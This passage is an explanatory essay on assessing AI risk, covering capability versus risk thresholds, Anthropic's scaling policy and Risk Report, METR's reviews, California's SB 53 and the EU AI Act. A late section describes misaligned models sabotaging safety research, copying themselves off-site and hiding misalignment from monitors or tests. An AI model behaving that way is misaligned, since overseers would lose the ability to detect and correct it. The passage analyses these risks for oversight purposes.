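Neither arrangement is easy to apply to the company that trained the underlying model. If criminals use the model to attack a hospital, the patients are not the model's users, and they may live in a country whose government had no say in the release.

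### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A company can make it harder to relax its standards later by writing down in advance which results would make it stop or add safeguards. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a given harm, for example "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills over 50 people". A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help.

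Capability thresholds have an advantage because people can test a model's capabilities now. Two teams can run the same test and compare results, and they can find that a model has crossed the threshold before anyone is hurt. Nobody can directly test whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and Murray and colleagues found that expert estimates can differ widely.

The argument for risk thresholds is that harm is what matters, and a capability is only one of its causes. A model that can break into networks is much less dangerous on an isolated computer than on a public website. The danger also depends on the number of attackers, the strength of the safeguards and the victims' defences. A capability threshold leaves out all of these, and it also misses harm from incompetence. The pharmacy's agent endangers Spanish-speaking customers because it is bad at noticing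 their warnings, so no list of dangerous abilities would catch the problem.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for its decisions. The pharmacy can do something similar with a performance limit. Suppose it will tolerate one death in 50 years instead of one in five. If deaths fall in proportion to missed warnings, the agent can miss only about four of the 1,500 warnings it receives each month, instead of 42. A tester could support this limit, a miss rate of 0.28%, by giving the agent about 1,100 representative warnings and finding no misses.

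The pharmacy can make this translation easily because it can count warnings. For a catastrophe, the company needs a risk model, such as a Bayesian network, to connect the capability to the harm. If the risk model is poor, the capability threshold may be set at the wrong level even if it is easy to test.

### Anthropic's thresholds in practice

Anthropic sets thresholds for its models in its Responsible Scaling Policy and publishes regular reports on the risks. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend), the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic changed two of the thresholds before this edition.

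Anthropic's threshold for AI research is now progress twice as fast as it was before AI sped it up. The company judged that it had not reached this threshold but qualified its confidence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold for new weapons now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who want to build such weapons. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

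The models therefore seem to fit the old wording but not the new. A company should be able to correct a threshold, since one written years earlier may turn out to be a poor sign of danger. But outsiders need to know what level of risk the threshold represents before they can judge whether the company has corrected it or only made it easier to meet. Neither of these thresholds comes with a probability of harm.

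A model can also cross a threshold while the risk it poses is low. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

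A company's response to a warning matters as much as where it sets the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 of the policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. In the decision bands for Codex, by contrast, some ratings meant that work had to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility and argues that a responsible company has far more influence on its rivals if it stays at the front. That may be true, but it gives the company a reason to continue at almost any level of risk, which is also an argument for letting someone else set the limit.

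### What the law requires of an assessment

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

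- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that includes their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they use outside assessors. It defines severity exactly but gives no figure for likelihood, so each company decides what "material" means. A company can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. Calvin complains that Anthropic has written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally.

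The pharmacy is outside this law because it does not train a large model and its agent injures customers one at a time. Even if a thousand pharmacies used the same agent and one patient died at each, a court might not count the deaths as a single incident.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it work out scenarios for each systemic risk, including loss of control and large cyberattacks, and estimate the risk's probability and severity. They compare the result with acceptance criteria they set in advance, allowing a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. The criteria must include tiers defined by what a model can do, and may also include estimates of risk.

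The Code calls for risk modelling and estimation that are at least "state of the art", but does not specify which methods qualify. The specialists at Jackson and colleagues' workshop could not agree on the right methods. A company may express its estimate as a probability distribution, a cell in a risk matrix or a single word such as "moderate". Two companies could therefore follow the Code and produce results that are not comparable.

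Article 9 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. It must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and consider the effects on children and other vulnerable people. It must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, which on paper is stricter than "reasonably practicable". The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider makes that judgement, and the article doesn't set an acceptable level.

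Article 9 does make the judgement easier to check, because the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand. The pharmacy's limit of 0.28% would be one such threshold, preferably tested separately for each language. Selling repeat medicines is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties would probably apply to the pharmacy's agent only if EU law treated it as part of a regulated product. The EU has also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

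### Standards and reported practice

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies the general method of ISO 31000 to AI. It describes sources of risk typical of AI and shows where risk management belongs in a system's life, from design to retirement. Because it contains guidance and no requirements, nobody can certify a company against it. It also keeps ISO 31000's focus on the organisation's own objectives, so following it would not by itself satisfy Article 9 of the EU AI Act.

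Companies' own reports give some idea of what they do in practice. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) reviews 31 reports that organisations sent to the OECD, an intergovernmental body, between June and September 2026. The OECD had published 25 such reports in 2025. The reports cover, among other subjects, how organisations identify and evaluate risks, protect their systems, govern themselves and handle incidents. The 2026 form combines tick boxes with written descriptions, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each applies it.

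The reports are voluntary, and organisations with little to show can choose not to submit one, so the reports are better evidence of what companies consider good practice than of what is typical. None of the form's seven themes deals specifically with who accepts the remaining risk, although a company could explain this under governance. A company can also tick the box for risk evaluation without saying whether an evaluation has ever stopped a launch.

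### A low rating that METR accepted on other grounds

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low", its February rating, to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating covers cases in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

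Anthropic builds its case from eight claims. Five of them cover three kinds of misalignment that could arise by accident in training:

| Misalignment | Before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

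Two more claims are that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, and that the risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low. The remaining claim, which supports much of the rest, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get round the company's oversight without leaving evidence.

Anthropic's evidence includes its experience with earlier models, its attempts to train misaligned models on purpose, its tests of the new models and its monitoring of their work. Most of this evidence is that Anthropic has not seen severe misalignment, and its strength depends on how well a model could hide it. To take invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned before any checks. If the checks would detect a misaligned model 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about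 1%. If they would detect it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. This is why the claim about covert capabilities matters so much. Anthropic acknowledges that models might be better at hiding misalignment, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), accepted the rating as their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed mainly because they thought the models were probably not yet capable of causing a catastrophe in these ways, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring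 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If an assessment would result in a rating of "low" whether the risk was low or high, the rating provides little information even when it is correct. Similarly, a pharmacist who approved every reorder without reading it would be right nearly every time, because most reorders are safe, but she would miss every dangerous one.

The grounds for a rating also determine how long it lasts. If a model is safe because it cannot do much damage, the next, more capable model needs a new argument. OpenAI's models already break into AISI's hardest test network, which suggests that limited capability will not support a low rating for long. Anthropic would then have to rely on the arguments about alignment and monitoring that the reviewers found weak. The OpenAI result does not prove that Anthropic's rating was wrong in July.

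Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their agreement is therefore weak confirmation that the risk was low, but their criticism of the argument is stronger because a reader can find gaps in an argument without seeing the company's other data.

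METR had reached similar verdicts before. In October 2025, METR (2025) thought an Anthropic report on Opus 4 might be overconfident about the model's behaviour and about monitoring, but accepted its conclusion, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a small staff survey with coarse questions, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own tests helped change its mind.

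Greater access has not made the evidence public. For a later study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR saw extensive internal data and could publish its main conclusions freely. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. This is a serious reason if faster progress is itself part of the danger, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's reading of data that METR says had several plausible interpretations.

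Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but has not done so, according to The Next Web. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. For example, Anthropic and METR agreed on the word "low", but one could have meant a 1 in 100 chance and the other a 1 in 10,000 chance.
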